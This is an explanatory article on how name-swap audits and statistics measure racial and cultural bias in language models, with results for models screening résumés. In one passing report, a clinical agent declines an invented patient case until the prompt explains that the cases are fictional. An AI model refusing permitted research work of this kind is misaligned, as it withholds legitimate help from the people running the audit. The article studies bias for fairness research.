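# Racial and cultural bias in large language models: what name audits and culture tests measure and show

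## What are racial and cultural bias in a language model, and why test for them with names?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A model shows racial bias when it treats people differently because of the race its input suggests. It shows cultural bias when it gets people's way of life wrong, or writes as if everyone shared one group's way of life. Researchers look for racial bias mainly by changing only the name in a request. They look for cultural bias mostly by asking about everyday life in different countries, or by checking whose customs appear in the model's answers when the request doesn't mention a country.

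In *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024), an interview from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the law professor Julian Nyarko describes a name change of this kind. A user asks GPT-4 how much to offer for a used bicycle. GPT-4 suggested $150 when the seller had a White-sounding name, such as Logan Becker, and $75 when the seller had a Black-sounding name, such as Jamal Washington. Only the name differed, so the name must account for the gap. It is less obvious what a model could infer about a bicycle from the seller's name, and whether using the name this way wrongs the seller.

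### Where a name gets its associations

A language model first learns from a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. For each passage, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and the training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. The model picks up associations with a name, without anyone writing a rule about it, because the name often appears near some words and numbers and rarely near others.

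Nyarko uses Craigslist, the American classified-ads site, as an example. Suppose that cars sell for less there when the seller has a Black-sounding name, partly because those sellers more often live in poorer areas. A model trained on such posts will then assign a higher probability to a lower price after such a name. This mechanism is plausible, but outsiders cannot trace the $75 to particular posts because OpenAI does not publish GPT-4's training text. The example also shows how hard it can be to separate prejudice from a true average. Black sellers may receive less on average, but this seller still gets half the offer for the same bicycle.

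The idea that text carries such associations is older than chatbots. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan tested it in 2017 on word embeddings, an earlier technique that turns each word into a list of numbers (a vector), so that words from similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Their Word-Embedding Association Test scores a word $w$, say a first name, against a set $A$ of pleasant words and a set $B$ of unpleasant ones:

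$$s(w, A, B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w, a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w, b)$$

The cosine is high when two vectors point in nearly the same direction, so a positive score means the name is closer to the pleasant words. The test then compares the scores of two sets of names. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) recounts that embeddings trained on large public collections such as Wikipedia and Google News consistently reproduced biases that psychologists had already measured in people with the Implicit Association Test. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) used larger lists of emotional words and, like the 2017 study, found that European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were.

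These results show that the associations are in the text and that a program trained on it will learn them, but not that a present-day chatbot acts on them. The results measure distances between vectors rather than decisions such as job offers, and a modern model goes through a second stage of training before its public release.

In that second stage, post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on judgements of which answers are better. This shapes how the model responds to users, and can suppress an association, leave it alone or push the model in the opposite direction. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, audited fourteen models as résumé screeners and suggest that changes in post-training explain why names affected a 2023 model differently from later ones. Their audit compares finished models, so it cannot separate the effect of post-training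 from that of everything else that changed between releases. Their explanation is still a good reason not to infer a model's behavior from its training text alone.

### Race, culture and what a name signals

Race is a social category that other people assign. An employer reading an application infers the applicant's race from whatever is on the page, and may not consider how the applicant identifies. Culture means the practices and expectations that a group of people share, such as when they eat the main meal of the day, who pays for a wedding, and how a younger person addresses an older one. Race and culture overlap but are not the same. An employer may see both a Nigerian engineer who moved to Houston last year and a fourth-generation Chicagoan as Black, though the two may have grown up with very different customs.

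A cue is anything in a prompt that may signal a person's group, such as dialect, a stated label ("a Black woman") or something the user mentioned earlier in the conversation. A name is an unusually compact cue because it can signal race and culture at once. Jamal, an ordinary Arabic name, suggests a Black American to an employer in Chicago but very little about race to an employer in Amman. Either employer might also guess at the man's religion or his family's habits. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that a name also conveys education, income and citizenship, which makes it an imperfect signal of race.

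One name can trigger both biases, but they are different faults. Racial bias in the bicycle case is unequal treatment, and the model should ignore the name and make the same offer for the same bicycle. Cultural bias can arise even when the model treats everyone the same. If it gives everyone identical advice on what to bring to a funeral, the advice will be wrong for much of the world. A model could therefore pass every test of equal treatment and still reflect a narrow view of how people live. Having the model guess users' customs from their names is not a safe fix, because it would stereotype people such as the many Jamals who have never fasted for Ramadan.

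### Who is harmed, and how

A language model's output can harm people by leaving them with less of something that matters, such as job interviews, medical care or money. Researchers often call this allocational harm. The output can also describe a group by a stereotype or leave the group out altogether (erasure), which researchers often call representational harm.

The same model can look quite different depending on whether a study measures its decisions or how it portrays people. Keita and colleagues gave each of 2,484 résumés several identities, keeping work history, education and skills the same, and had five models estimate a salary, recommend jobs and write a short rationale. In the role of a recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated on average $899 more for the male version of a White candidate than for the female version. Its rationales also described the female version with more words for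 warmth and fewer for agency. This difference in portrayal is somewhat weaker evidence of bias, because the researchers had put gender-coded phrases into the résumés (an "understanding" professional, a "technical" one) and the rationales largely followed them. The study's clearest contrast was by gender, and its race differences were less consistent across models.

Decisions are easier to count than portrayals, which have to be scored with a word list or by a human reader, and people disagree about what counts as a stereotype. The two also overlap in practice, since an applicant can lose the interview because of a lukewarm rationale even when the salary estimate is fair.

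The name in a prompt may belong to the user or to someone else. Jamal Washington was the seller, and another person was typing, so he loses money through a conversation he never sees and can't object to. A chatbot can also respond to the user's own name, since it often has access to an account name. Nyarko gives the example of a chatbot that gives more cautious financial advice to users with Black-sounding names. Those users see only their own answer and can't tell that another name would have produced a different one.

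Bias is also harder to judge when the name belongs to the user. Nyarko points out that people with less money should usually invest more cautiously and that users with Black-sounding names have fewer resources on average, so advice that varies by name might even leave users more satisfied. Nyarko argues that using a name as a stand-in for wealth should at least be a deliberate choice rather than an accident of training. The adviser could instead ask the user how much money they have. The argument against relying on names is weaker for customs and language, where a user may want some adaptation. This is one reason results about sellers or job applicants do not automatically apply to users.

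### The hiring experiments behind the method

A name audit gives a model prompts that are identical except for the name and compares the outputs. Testers use names because asking a model outright whether it values Black and White sellers differently reveals little. According to Stanford HAI's interview, OpenAI's models mostly refuse to give a straight answer to direct questions about racial differences, and outsiders cannot inspect a closed model. A name fits naturally into a request, so the tester can avoid the direct question and needs only the outputs.

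Economists and sociologists had faced a similar problem when studying employers. Two workers who look alike in ordinary survey data may look different to an employer, so a gap in pay or employment proves little about discrimination. Earlier researchers sent matched pairs of actors to interviews, but no two actors are identical, and they knew what the study was about, which could change how they behaved.

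In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) tested employers with invented résumés instead of live applicants. In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 ads in Boston and Chicago Sunday newspapers for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs. They sent most employers four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. They considered signaling race through membership of a minority organization, but thought this might convey more than race. Because they assigned the names at random, nothing else differed systematically between the two groups across the 4,870 résumés.

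Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. The researchers estimated that a White name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience would. Stronger résumés didn't close the gap. They raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

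Most employers called nobody. Of the 1,323 ads, 111 produced more callbacks for White names and 46 produced more for Black names. Chance alone will produce some results in each direction, so a single pair of résumés is almost no evidence about an employer. The evidence of bias is the imbalance between the two totals. Bertrand and Mullainathan also noted that they measured callbacks rather than jobs or wages, that some employers may not have noticed the names, and that the results do not represent Black Americans whose names are not distinctive.

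Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, scaled up this design to find out which companies discriminate. They sent more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 very large firms, aiming for 125 jobs per firm, each in a different county. Each job normally received eight applications in four pairs, each with one Black and one White name. Employers contacted 25.1% of White-named applicants and 23.0% of Black-named applicants within 30 days. After adjustment for other characteristics, the gap was 2.1 percentage points.

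White names had a 50% advantage in the 2004 experiment and about a 9% advantage in the 2022 one. Much of the drop is because employers responded to far more of the later applications, so a gap of similar size in percentage points is a smaller proportion. Discrimination also varied widely between firms. In the later experiment, the fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the researchers could say with high statistical confidence that 23 firms discriminated. They measured unequal treatment "however motivated", so the method suits language models, where it is unclear what a motive would be.

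Later papers disagree about the size of the 2022 gap. Keita and colleagues quote 2.1 points. Gao and colleagues quote 1.6, and describe it as the gap within employers after adjustment for employer and occupation. The original article supports 2.1, which is its estimate of the average effect of a distinctively Black name across the whole experiment. The number 1.6 does occur in the article, with other meanings:

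- It is the race gap for one narrow reference group, namely men not over 40 who list no club, no pronouns and no associate degree.
- It is also one estimate of how far the race gap varies from firm to firm. That is a standard deviation, so it measures spread and not the gap itself.
- And it is the penalty that White applicants paid for listing an LGBTQ club.

The 1.6-point gap that Gao and colleagues describe does not appear in the main text of Kline and colleagues' article, and the study's design gives little reason to expect it. Black and White names went to the same jobs at the same firms in almost equal numbers, so adjusting for employer and occupation should barely change the gap. When Kline and colleagues average the gap firm by firm, they get 1.9 points. Gao and colleagues found a 2.12-point gap in GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, and describe it as larger than the gap among human employers,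 but it is about the same size as the correct figure for those employers.

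## How is a name audit built and read?

An audit starts with a choice of groups, and it can't find anything about a group that its designers leave out. Gao and colleagues compared Black names with White names and men's names with women's. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) crossed four racial or ethnic categories with two genders to make eight groups. Each extra group needs its own names and adds comparisons. With eight groups, comparing each of the others with White men already takes seven comparisons.

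### Choosing the names

The tester then needs names that strongly suggest one group. Most lists come from mortgage applications, voter files or surveys.

Tzioumis (2018), in *Demographic aspects of first names*, used about 2.66 million first names from American mortgage applications, where applicants report their own race. The paper lists 4,250 first names and the share of each name's bearers who belong to each of six racial and ethnic groups. Because shares based on only a few people are unreliable, Tzioumis dropped names with fewer than 30 bearers, except those with 15 to 29 bearers who all belonged to one group, such as the 16 applicants named Tomislav, who were all White. Rosenman, Olivella and Imai (2023), in *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*, calculated these shares for about 136,000 first names using the voter files of six Southern states.

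These shares depend on who is in the records. The mortgage data are 82.3% White and 4.2% Black, and the voter files are 62.8% White and 21.8% Black. Suppose one in 1,000 Black people and one in 10,000 White people have a certain name. About a third of the Black and White mortgage applicants with that name would be Black, compared with more than three-quarters of the Black and White voters with it. Rosenman and colleagues think the mortgage list probably understates the Black share of a name and their own list slightly overstates it. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* describes a correction that multiplies each group's count by the ratio of its census total to its mortgage total and then recalculates the shares.

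Records show who has a name, but an audit also depends on what the name suggests to others. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, therefore collected ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, had 4,026 people judge 600 full names. The researchers had first picked common names with a high share of bearers in one group. The minimum share was 90% for White, Hispanic and Asian first names, but only 80% for Black first names and 45% for Black surnames, because fewer names are distinctive of Black Americans. Respondents recognized the intended race of 85% of names from their own group and 71% of names from other groups.

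The choice of list matters more than one might expect. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, took the 50 most strongly associated names for each combination of race and gender from the mortgage, voter and survey lists. No name appeared on all three lists for any group:

| Source | Some names for Black men | Some names for White men |
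|---|---|---|
| Voter files | Jamarion, Tyquan | Boruch, Colter, Patryk |
| Mortgage applications | Percy, Roosevelt | Bjorn, Shlomo, Stavros |
| Survey ratings | Jamal, Marcus | Brian, Greg, Todd |

Ranking names by the share of people with each name who belong to one group favors rare names. Many of the "White" names from the two sets of records are Jewish, Polish, Greek or Scandinavian, and a model may well respond to those specific backgrounds rather than to whiteness.

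Tonneau and colleagues found that the three lists of names shifted models' answers in nearly the same way, compared with prompts that had no name (a correlation of about 0.99). But Black and White names also shifted the answers in nearly the same way as each other, so most of the shift seems to come from adding any name at all. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence that the lists are interchangeable than it appears.

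An audit also needs several names per group, because each name has associations of its own. Elder and Hayes had people rate 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics, and the ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and gender. If Greg is the only White male name in an audit, readers can't separate the effect of race from the effect of that particular name. Running the prompt more times makes the estimate for Greg more precise but doesn't solve this problem.

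The result of a name audit can depend on which names represent a group. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked models to rate patients' pain from 0 to 10, using two names for each group. One model, Gemma 3 12B, rated patients from the other seven groups 0.133 points higher on average than Greg Baker, one of the two White male names, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh, the other. If they had used only Greg Baker, they might have concluded that the model rates White men's pain lower than everyone else's. Larger audits use more names per group. Nghiem and colleagues, for example, used 40 first names for each.

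### Writing the cases and asking the question

An audit places the names in a text, such as a résumé or a patient's history. Gao and colleagues paired invented candidates with about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. Nghiem and colleagues built résumés from task descriptions in the US Department of Labor's occupational database, so that no language model contributed to the wording.

A case must leave the model something to decide. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in each case. Two of their four models copied that number every time, so their answers couldn't vary with the name, and the researchers removed the rating. A résumé so strong that every version gets an interview would hide bias in the same way.

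Auditors should add the name only after the rest of the case is fixed. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes an automated audit in which a language model first writes a neutral candidate and then adds signs of identity. The model may add stereotyped details in that second step. A simple program that replaces one name with another avoids this problem. Nghiem and colleagues gave the men and women of each racial group the same surname, so only the first name signaled gender.

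An accidental difference in wording can still spoil a pair. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a clinical agent, a model that works through a patient's case in steps, from triage to prescribing. They varied a one-line description of the patient instead of a name. In a four-case pilot, one prescribing decision changed in three cases when the patient became a Black woman on Medicaid. They then noticed that the comparison prompt had extra wording. The agent had declined the original version, and the reissued prompt explained that the cases were invented, so the patient description alone may not explain the change.

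The tester must also decide whether to ask for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking, since this choice can change the results. Gao and colleagues told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" about one candidate at a time. The two candidates in a pair never appeared together, so the model could not detect that only their names differed.

The temperature setting controls how random the model's choice of words is. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable next word. Gao and colleagues used 0, which makes answers easier to reproduce, but Bellibatlu and colleagues argue that an audit should use the same setting as the deployed system. If a name raises the probability of "yes" from 49% to 51%, it changes the answer every time at temperature 0, but raises the callback rate by only two percentage points with ordinary sampling.

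### The callback gap and McNemar's test

Each pair of answers can come out in four ways. Let $a$ be the number of pairs in which both candidates get a yes, $b$ the number in which only the White-named candidate does, $c$ the number in which only the Black-named candidate does, and $d$ the number in which neither does. With $n$ pairs in total, the callback gap in percentage points is

$$\text{gap} = 100\left(\frac{a+b}{n} - \frac{a+c}{n}\right) = 100\,\frac{b-c}{n}$$

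Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo on 24,024 pairs and found $b = 953$ and $c = 443$. The gap is $(953 - 443)/24{,}024$, or 2.12 percentage points in favor of White names.

The $a$ pairs cancel out of the formula, and the $d$ pairs count only toward the total. A pair in which both candidates get the same answer doesn't favor either name, so only the 1,396 discordant pairs show which names the model favors.

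If the model had no overall leaning, each discordant pair would be like the toss of a fair coin. In 1,396 tosses one expects about 698 heads, and chance alone would rarely move the count by more than 40. The White name won 953 times. McNemar's test expresses this imbalance as a single number:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{509^2}{1{,}396} \approx 186$$

Subtracting 1 corrects slightly for approximating whole-number counts with a smooth curve. If there were no real leaning, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in about 5% of audits and 10.8 in about one in a thousand, so a value of 186 would almost never occur by chance.

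The statistic measures the strength of the evidence and not the size of the gap. If the same 1,396 discordant pairs had come from an audit with only 3,000 pairs, the statistic would still be 186, but the gap would be 17 points. Three models from the audit show how differently the two can behave:

| Model | White name only | Black name only | Discordant pairs | Gap (points) | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
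| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 | 186 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.67 | 47 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.16 | 0.5 |

GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in twice as many pairs as GPT-3.5-turbo, but the differences were split almost evenly between favoring the White name and favoring the Black name. Gemma-4-31B-it rarely gave different answers, and when it did, it usually favored the Black name. An even split doesn't prove that names are irrelevant, because a model's preference for White names in some jobs could cancel out its preference for Black names in others.

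### Shared job postings and many tests

The coin-toss reasoning assumes the pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues drew four pairs for each of 6,006 postings, and something in a posting might push the results of all four the same way. In the extreme case, the four pairs would amount to one observation, and the audit would have a quarter of the evidence it seemed to have.

They dealt with this by resampling whole postings. They drew 6,006 postings at random from the original set, allowing repeats, recalculated the gap, and repeated the process 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives the confidence interval, which runs from 1.82 to 2.43 points for GPT-3.5-turbo. The ordinary formula, which treats all 24,024 pairs as independent, gives the same interval to two decimal places, so the clustering hardly affected this interval.

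But pairs can share names as well as postings, and this resampling does not account for shared names. The interval applies only to the names on the lists that Gao and colleagues used, and a different set of names could produce a gap outside it.

Clustering matters most when there are few cases. In their first study, Young and Matthews had 30 or 60 pairs per comparison, all from six medical cases. If the case is the independent unit, the strongest possible result is that all six lean the same way, however often the model answers. Chance would produce that result 2 times in 64, or about 3%. The researchers relied mainly on 50 other cases in their second study.

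Even a 3% probability of a result at least as extreme by chance (the p-value) is weak evidence when an audit includes many tests. If fourteen unbiased models are each tested independently with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{14}$, or about 51%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with fourteen models, a model's p-value must be below 0.05/14, or about 0.0036. Gemini-2.5-flash (0.041) and Grok-4.1-fast (0.019) meet the ordinary 0.05 threshold but not this one.

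The Bonferroni correction is strict and can miss real differences. Holm's procedure gives the same protection against false alarms but is less likely to miss real differences. It holds the smallest p-value to the full Bonferroni threshold and relaxes the threshold step by step for the others. Another approach controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings.

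The conclusion can also depend on which tests one groups together. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons and found 25 results below the 5% threshold, where chance alone could produce up to 69 on average. None remained significant when they controlled the false discovery rate over the whole study, but six did under Holm's correction over the seven comparisons made for one model and one outcome. Both calculations are legitimate. The first addresses whether there is good evidence of bias anywhere in the panel, while the second is closer to what a hospital would want to know about the one model it plans to use.

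### How often a model disagrees with itself

A model may give two candidates different answers because of their names, or because its answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. The noise floor is how often the answer changes when the tester runs the identical prompt again.

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 invented patient cases through one clinical agent ten times each and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per case. Ten runs give 45 pairs of answers for each decision in each case, or 4,320 pairs in all. The answers differed in 374 pairs, so the noise floor, the rate of disagreement between runs of the same case, was 8.7%. It ranged from 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances, for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. All of the first agent's noise came from 21 borderline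 combinations of case and decision, and the other 75 came out the same in all ten runs.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not always remove the noise. It did for three of four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but a model on a commercial service still changed its answer in 22 of 960 comparisons. Such services process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can cause tiny rounding differences that change the answer when two options are nearly tied. Some of the discordant pairs in the hiring audit may therefore be noise, even though Gao and colleagues treated the answers as fixed. This doesn't undermine McNemar's test, because random changes are equally likely in either direction.

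Noise is a bigger problem for the flip rate, the share of counterfactual pairs in which the answer changes. It is tempting to compare the flip rate with the noise floor and declare the model fair if the flip rate is lower. A small example shows why this fails. Suppose that a model advances a certain candidate 40% of the time under a White name and 20% of the time under a Black name:

- Two runs with the White name disagree 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time, which is the noise floor for that name.
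- In a pair with one White and one Black name, only the White name gets a yes 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of the time, and only the Black name does 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of the time. The flip rate is 44%.

The flip rate is below the floor, yet the White name doubles the candidate's chances. The general relation, which Bellibatlu and colleagues derive, is

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{f_W + f_B}{2} + (p_W - p_B)^2$$

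where $p_W$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of a yes under each name and $f_W$ and $f_B$ are the two noise floors. The Black name's floor is 32%, so the average floor is 40%, and the squared difference adds 4 points. Part of the trap is measuring the floor under only one name. The other part is the squaring, which makes even serious gaps nearly invisible: a ten-point difference in callbacks adds just one point to the flip rate.

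McNemar's test does much better because it uses the direction of each change. With 100 such candidates, about 32 pairs would be expected to favor the White name and 12 the Black name, which gives a statistic of 8.2, well above the 3.84 threshold. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend using a test like McNemar's to check direction, and reporting each flip rate beside the floor for the same decision under both versions of the prompt.

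The noise floor also has to be measured the same way as the comparison. Some models accept a seed, a number that fixes their random choices. In one part of the pain study, which stated race and sex outright, changing the patient altered Gemma 3 12B's decision on strong opioids in 5.7% of pairs that shared a seed. The noise floor was 17.9%, but it came from repeated runs of one prompt, which had to use different seeds. When Young and Matthews also compared patients across different seeds, the rate was 19.3%, slightly above the floor.

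### "No difference found" and "smaller than X"

A test that finds no significant difference may mean that the model treats the groups alike, or that the audit was too small to notice. One way to tell is to calculate the smallest gap that the audit would probably have caught. Young and Matthews use the formula

$$\text{minimum detectable difference} = 2.80 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs and $n$ is the number of independent pairs. The factor 2.80 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold.

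In the hiring audit, GPT-5.4-mini favored the White name in 871 of 24,024 pairs and the Black name in 904. The formula gives a minimum detectable gap of about 0.5 points for these results. An audit with 200 pairs and the same proportion of discordant ones could reliably detect only gaps of about 5.4 points or more. It would usually miss a gap like the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues measured among large employers, so a result of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that there was no gap.

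An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a gap larger than a chosen margin X in either direction. The tester ideally chooses X before seeing any results, then runs two one-sided tests, one for each direction. In practice, the gap counts as equivalent to zero if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −X and +X.

Gao and colleagues do not report equivalence tests, but their results illustrate the difference between finding no significant gap and showing that any gap is small. Neither GPT-5.4-mini nor Claude 3 Haiku has a gap that differs significantly from zero. GPT-5.4-mini's 95% interval runs from −0.48 to +0.21, so any gap is probably smaller than half a point. Claude 3 Haiku's runs from −0.73 to +0.02, and even the narrower 90% interval reaches nearly −0.7. The audit therefore found no clear difference for Claude 3 Haiku, but a gap of more than half a point in favor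 of Black names remains quite possible.

Very large audits make trivial differences statistically significant. Nghiem and colleagues analyzed 928,568 résumé summaries and found significant differences in length between groups, but the largest was 0.71 tokens, less than a typical word.

No statistical test can determine which differences are too small to matter. Even a gap of half a percentage point in callback rates amounts to 5,000 callbacks among a million applicants. For pain ratings, Young and Matthews chose a margin of one point, half the change that patients with chronic pain consider important. They concede that this is generous and also report results for tighter margins. Their first study found no significant difference in strong-opioid recommendations either, but it could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

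## Do language models treat job applicants differently by race?

Language models often treat applicants differently by race, but the differences are usually small and don't consistently favor one group. Audits from 2024 reached opposite conclusions, sometimes about the same model. In a June 2026 comparison of fourteen models, the oldest favored White names, while every later one either favored Black names or showed no clear preference.

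### The audits of 2024

For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used a public records request to obtain applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 applicants who had both a résumé and a recorded interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders, by changing the name, title and pronouns. They also replaced the applicant's college with one of three Texas universities, picked at random, because a historically Black college could contradict a White-sounding name. They gave each model the résumé and interview transcript and had it write a summary and rate the candidate from 1 to 5.

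The eight models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. In general, they rated the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than the White ones, with smaller gaps in Mistral's models. The district is unusually diverse, so the models might have been matching teachers to pupils by race. The researchers tested this by substituting a mostly White district in West Virginia, and GPT-3.5 still favored the minority versions. They later extended the audit to eleven models in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025). According to the paper's *Supplemental Material*, the differences in ratings would change hiring rates by a few percentage points, with the largest changes when the employer hires only the top-rated candidates.

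An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, asked five models to write an email telling an applicant the outcome of a job application. The prompts included no résumé and didn't state the outcome, so the model had to choose it. The researchers combined 300 first names with 820 prompts, which varied the job, the wording and the applicant's stated level of qualification. This produced more than two million emails. A simple classifier sorted them into acceptances and rejections with the names hidden.

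In the seven job settings tested on all five models, the acceptance rates of the most and least favored groups differed by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Hispanic men had the lowest rate in three of the five models, and Black women had the highest rate in three. The name mattered most for borderline candidates. Mistral 7B accepted about 98% of "highly qualified" applicants with either White or Hispanic male names, but among "somewhat qualified" applicants it accepted 52.8% of White men and 45.1% of Hispanic men.

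White names did much better when a model had to choose one candidate. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B lists of four names, one each White, Black, Hispanic and Asian, and told the models that the candidates had similar education and experience. GPT-3.5 chose White names most often in 30 of 40 occupations when the candidates were men and in 35 when they were women. For Llama 3, the numbers were 18 and 29. GPT-3.5 chose Black names most often in only one occupation, rapper.

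In the same study, both models also proposed salaries, one candidate at a time. When the prompt included a biography, average offers differed by up to 5% between groups with identical biographies. The favored group depended on the question, even with the same names and models. Without a biography, both models usually offered White men the most, but they had picked White women most often from lists containing both genders.

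Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested software that ranks résumés by how well they match a job description. They used three embedding models that process whole documents, and counted the 10% of résumés closest to the job description as selected. Across nine occupations and three models, White names had a significant advantage in 23 of 27 tests.

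That result depended heavily on how common the names were. The White names appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black male names, roughly the ratio of White to Black people in the United States. When the researchers used White names as rare as the Black ones, the pattern reversed, with Black names having the advantage in 14 tests and White names in 6. The models may therefore have been responding partly to unfamiliar names rather than to race. This would still disadvantage Black applicants, whose names are rarer on average, but it would call for a different remedy.

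Audits in 2025 did not settle the question. Karvonen and Marks, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), found differences of up to 12% in interview rates after adding realistic details such as company names. Keita and colleagues note that these differences favored Black and female candidates. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to a copy without one. Some models scored the named versions lower, and others scored them higher. One model, which the study calls Gemini-fast, gave lower scores to an underqualified résumé when it had a Black, Hispanic or White name than when it had none. A lower score for a Black-named résumé than for a nameless one is therefore not evidence of racial bias without a White-named résumé for comparison.

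### Fourteen models, one test

These studies used different tasks, so comparing their results by date can't show whether models changed. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by having all fourteen models judge the same 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job postings. In the table, a positive gap means the model favored White names, and a negative gap means it favored Black names.

| Model | Release | Candidates advanced | Gap (points) | 95% interval |
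|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | −0.73 to +0.02 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | −0.40 to +0.07 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.73 to −0.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | −0.61 to +0.27 |
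| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −1.42 to −0.66 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.94 to −0.44 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | −0.75 to −0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −1.32 to −0.73 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.87 to −0.47 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 |

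(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

All thirteen models after GPT-3.5-turbo lean toward Black names. The difference is statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for seven models, significant only without the correction for two, and not significant either way for four.

The size of the lean doesn't consistently change with release date across the panel. Gao and colleagues suggest that models first overshot and then moved toward neutrality, and OpenAI's models fit that pattern, going from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. But GLM-5.1, the newest model, has the second-largest lean toward Black names. Llama-3.1-8B has the largest, while Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta released four months later, shows almost none.

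Gaps in percentage points are also hard to compare between models that advance very different shares of candidates. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of candidates. Because it rejected so few, a 2.12-point gap means it rejected Black-named candidates roughly a quarter more often than White-named ones. Llama-3.1-8B has a larger gap in points, but its Black-named candidates were only about 7% more likely to advance than White-named ones.

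The test used real job postings, but the prompts included only each posting's firm, job title, location and date, not its duties or requirements. The share of candidates a model advanced could also change greatly for reasons unrelated to race. In a companion test of gender, GPT-oss-120b advanced 45% of candidates, compared with 13% in the race test. The paper describes the prompt as identical throughout and gives no reason for the difference. The comparison within each pair is still fair, but the overall rates look unstable.

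### How solid is the early end of the trend?

The claim that bias reversed between 2023 and 2024 depends on GPT-3.5-turbo, the only 2023 model in the panel. Other audits tested GPT-3.5 too, and they don't agree that it favors White names:

| Audit | What GPT-3.5 had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate a teaching application | Higher ratings for Black, Hispanic and Asian names |
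| An and colleagues | Write an acceptance or rejection email | White names ahead of Black names by 0.4 points, which could easily be chance |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Choose one of four names | White names chosen most often in most occupations |
| Gao and colleagues | Say yes or no to one candidate | White names ahead of Black names by 2.12 points |

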